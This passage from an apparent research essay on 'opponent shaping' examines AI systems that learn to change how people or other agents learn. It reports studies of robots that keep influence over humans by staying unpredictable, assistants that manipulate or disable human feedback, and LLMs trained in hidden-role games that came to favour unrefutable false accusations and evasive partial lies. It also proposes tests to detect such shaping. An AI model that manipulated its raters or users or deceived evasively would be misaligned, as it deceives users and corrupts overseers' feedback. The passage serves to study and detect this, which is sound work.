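An assistant can influence users in more ways than a recommender can, since it can argue, sympathise and remember. But training could favour slowly changing the user only if the company rewarded results across many conversations. Opponent shaping describes learning from raters' feedback least well, because ordinary RLHF does not reward an answer for changing the raters.

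A business decision could change any of these. If a company started choosing assistants by how much people use them after a year, the assistant column would look much more like the feed column, without any advance in the technology.

### Rival descriptions

Four other descriptions compete with opponent shaping, and each leaves out something different.

**Reward hacking** means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The term fits GPT-4o's flattery well, but it would also fit an assistant that made its raters careless, and the two problems need different fixes. If a reward model has copied a mistake that raters make, better instructions and new ratings may help. But if the raters have changed, new ratings from the same people will carry the change into the next reward model.

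**Performative prediction**, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020, represents people's reactions as a shift in the data that depends on the model a company deploys. Dean and Morgenstern point out that much of this work assumes the shift has no memory, so a given model always produces the same population, whatever people experienced before. This assumption may suit loan applicants who adjust to a new credit score, but it can't represent investment, because a month of building trust would make no difference to what happens when exploitation begins. More recent versions add memory, which brings them closer to opponent shaping.

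**Leader-follower games**, also called Stackelberg games, model a system that plans around people's best replies. In opponent shaping, the system also predicts how people's way of replying will change.

In **influence through shared people**, one AI system changes what another learns by acting on a person the other learns from. In the vaccine example from *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, two people want different mixes of two vaccines, and each has an assistant that uses people's stated preferences to learn what to make. One assistant can poison the other person so that he gives no feedback. His assistant then can't learn from him which mix he wants, which is to the first assistant's advantage.

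The same document proposes training assistants to assume that people want similar things. The other person's honest answer is then useful evidence about what the assistant's own user wants, which gives the assistant a reason not to manipulate that person. A reader objected that this works only until the assistant has learned enough and can start manipulating, a weakness the proposal's author had already listed.

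An everyday counterpart would be two companies' chatbots that share the same users. Hwang and colleagues found that people's views of different chatbots can converge, so one company's flattering style might change the ratings people give its competitor. Nothing suggests that any chatbot has learned to gain from this.

These descriptions can overlap. An assistant that spent months making raters careless would be hacking its reward and shaping the raters at the same time.

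### Cars and drones that people learn to ignore

The closest direct comparison tested on people comes from robotics. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot keeps its influence as people get used to it. A simulated self-driving car earned reward for slowing a human driver down without a crash. They first used a leader-follower method, in which the car treated every encounter as a new game and assumed the driver would respond in the best way.

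Ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, while 45 people online chose from a menu whether to yield or pass. Everyone met the car 36 times across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car influenced participants at first, but by the last encounters the online group passed it significantly more often, and the people at the wheel got significantly further along the road. The people at the wheel had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving is unlikely to explain the change.

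The car's influence may have faded because a leader needs its threats to be believable. The car lost reward in a crash, and a driver who had seen it back down could ignore its threats.

The researchers then built a car that considers several possible rules for how a driver's strategy will change, updates the probability of each, and uses these estimates to plan. Twenty people interacted with this car, the leader-follower car, and a version of the leader-follower car with random noise in its movements, 30 times each on the highway and at the intersection. All three cars influenced people early on, but only the car that modelled changes in the driver kept its influence. Drivers also made less progress with it than with either alternative. The noisy car's results suggest that slightly erratic movement isn't enough to keep influencing people.

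In another experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. One version of the drone earned extra reward for keeping people unsure of its goals, and it switched between giving way early and giving way late. This version spent less time backing away from people than a leader-follower drone did. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) had already reported that robots keep their influence longer when people find them harder to predict.

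This supports the central idea of opponent shaping, that planning around a person's learning can work where planning around a fixed reply fails. But the drone kept its influence by preventing people from learning what it would do, which is different from teaching them a new habit or taste. The evidence is also weaker than the significance tests suggest, because the main tests for the drone and the final driving study treated repeated encounters with the same person as independent. The researchers also gave these robots a model of how people change to use in planning, so the studies don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

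### Tests that tell shaping from exploiting a fixed weakness

**Freeze the learner.** If a system profits from changing someone, its tactic should lose its value when that person can't change. Take an investor in the trust game who starts by sending 4 units a round, which the experimenter triples to 12. A generous trustee repays 75% for three rounds and a third after that. A stingy one keeps everything. Suppose the investor responds from round four by sending 12 units to the generous trustee but only 2 to the stingy one, while a frozen copy of the investor always sends 4. The trustee's earnings over ten rounds are then:

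| Trustee | Investor who learns | Frozen investor |
|---|---|---|
| Generous at first | 177 | 65 |
| Keeps everything | 78 | 120 |

Generosity benefits the trustee only if the investor learns, so a trustee retrained with the frozen investor should stop being generous. A tactic that relied on a fixed weakness in the investor would persist after the same retraining.

Freezing the learner without retraining the system gives a less clear answer. Khan and colleagues stopped their learner's updates after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma. Their shaper detected the change and switched to exploiting the learner's fixed policy, averaging −0.8 per round. A version with no memory of earlier episodes didn't adapt, and averaged −1.25. So a system that continues a tactic against a frozen learner might be exploiting a fixed weakness, or it might be a shaper that can't detect that shaping no longer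 works. Looking at the system's reward, and at a retrained version, helps to distinguish these two explanations.

Researchers can't stop a person from learning, but they can pair the trustee with a new person in every round, so that early generosity can't win more trust from the same person later. The new people must not know how the trustee behaved before, or its reputation would still affect how much they trust it.

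To look for investment, the researcher compares each action with the one that would have earned the most immediately, and checks whether the agent later recovers the difference because the other party has changed. In the Coin Game, Khan and colleagues' shaper encouraged new learners to prefer coins of their own colour, then increasingly exploited that preference. It also tested each learner at the start of an episode, cooperating about 15% of the time before either agent had taken a coin and about 25% once the learner had cooperated.

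Exploration can look like investment, since a system that tries something new also gives up reward. But exploration benefits the system through what it learns, even if the other party stays the same, so freezing the other party's learning distinguishes the two here as well.

A system may also win by stopping the other party from learning anything. Khan and colleagues found that experienced agents in the Coin Game could take every coin before a beginner reached one, so they recommend checking that a beginner can still learn when it plays against an ordinary trained agent. An equivalent check for an assistant would compare its users' progress with that of people using an equally capable assistant that was trained differently.

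Varying how fast the learner learns could help distinguish shaping from exploiting a fixed weakness. In the two-number example used to explain LOLA, the shaper's best move against a learner with step size η is θ1 = 2η, which is 0 if the learner never changes, 0.5 at η = 0.25 and 1 at η = 0.5. A shaper that trains separately with each learner should therefore sacrifice more when the learner responds faster, while a system that exploits a fixed weakness should behave much the same with all of them.

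The pattern won't always be this simple. M-FOS gained partly because its learner was slow, and it relied on extortion when the learner adapted almost perfectly. The test should therefore compare tactics as well as scores.

An experimenter can vary how quickly and clearly people see the results of their choices. In the contest with two options, the experimenter could also show participants what the other option would have paid. If participants then stopped favouring the target, this would show that the steering had depended on hiding evidence from them, but it would not by itself show that the system had planned around their learning.

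### Agents trained in multiplayer games

Developers increasingly train language models in games with several players, where models might learn to steer others. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three games in which a hidden side tries to avoid detection by the majority. They first trained the model to imitate winning players. It then played one seat alongside frozen copies of itself, against a fixed opponent, Gemma-3-27B, and earned reward for winning.

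The win rates below cover those three games and three others that the model had not trained on. The unseen opponent was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Side and opponent | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, against the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority, against an unseen opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden, against the training opponent | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden, against an unseen opponent | 37.5% | 37.5% |

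The majority side's skills, such as coordinating votes, carried over to a new opponent, but the hidden side's gains didn't, which suggests that those gains came from exploiting Gemma's particular habits. The model had little opportunity to learn to shape how the other players learn across games, because their weights never changed and its reward came from the game in progress. It could still learn to influence what they believed during a game.

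The hidden side also changed how it deceived. It accused players it knew to be innocent in 34% of its speeches, up from 22%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. He and colleagues conclude that the model came to favour accusations that the game's record could not refute. Part of this habit also appeared outside the games, in assistant conversations where the model had a reason to conceal bad news. Longer training reduced outright falsehoods there from 47% to 31%, which would have looked like an improvement in an evaluation that counted only false statements. But partial lies, such as evasive answers, rose from 27% to 45%.

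No people took part in He and colleagues' games. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) tested an earlier system with people. The system was trained with reinforcement learning to choose among actions that a language model suggested. When it joined six human players, who knew which player was the AI, it won about as often as a person did. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) compared models with people on 51 recorded matches of the same game. The trained models identified players' sides more accurately than the human players, who were right 76.1% of the time. This is evidence that models can read people, which shaping requires, but neither result shows whether anyone played differently afterwards.

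Evaluators could test such an agent with a frozen partner, an unfamiliar partner, and a partner that remembers earlier games and learns from them. The results would call for different responses:

- **It gains only against the partner it trained with.** The agent has probably learned that partner's weaknesses. Its success says little about people, but developers should check whether deceptive habits have spread to other tasks, as they did in He and colleagues' experiment.
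- **It gains equally against frozen and learning partners, including unfamiliar ones.** The agent has a general skill or has found a weakness that many players share. Tests with people should then measure immediate persuasion and deception.
- **It gives up reward early and gains more as a partner learns, and the tactic disappears after retraining with frozen partners.** This is strong evidence of shaping. Developers would need to test the agent over many sessions before giving it memory and regular users, and check whether its partners end up better or worse off.
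- **It shows no sign of shaping.** This is reassuring only for the horizon and partners in its training. If a developer later rewards the agent across a series of games with partners who remember, the old result no longer applies.

A trial with people would need the same participants to return for many games. Some would play with the trained agent and others with an equally skilled agent trained only on single games. Both groups would then play with an unfamiliar partner. If only the first group had acquired new habits, and those habits had earned the agent more in later games, that would be the most important result, and it could not be found by measuring win rates alone.
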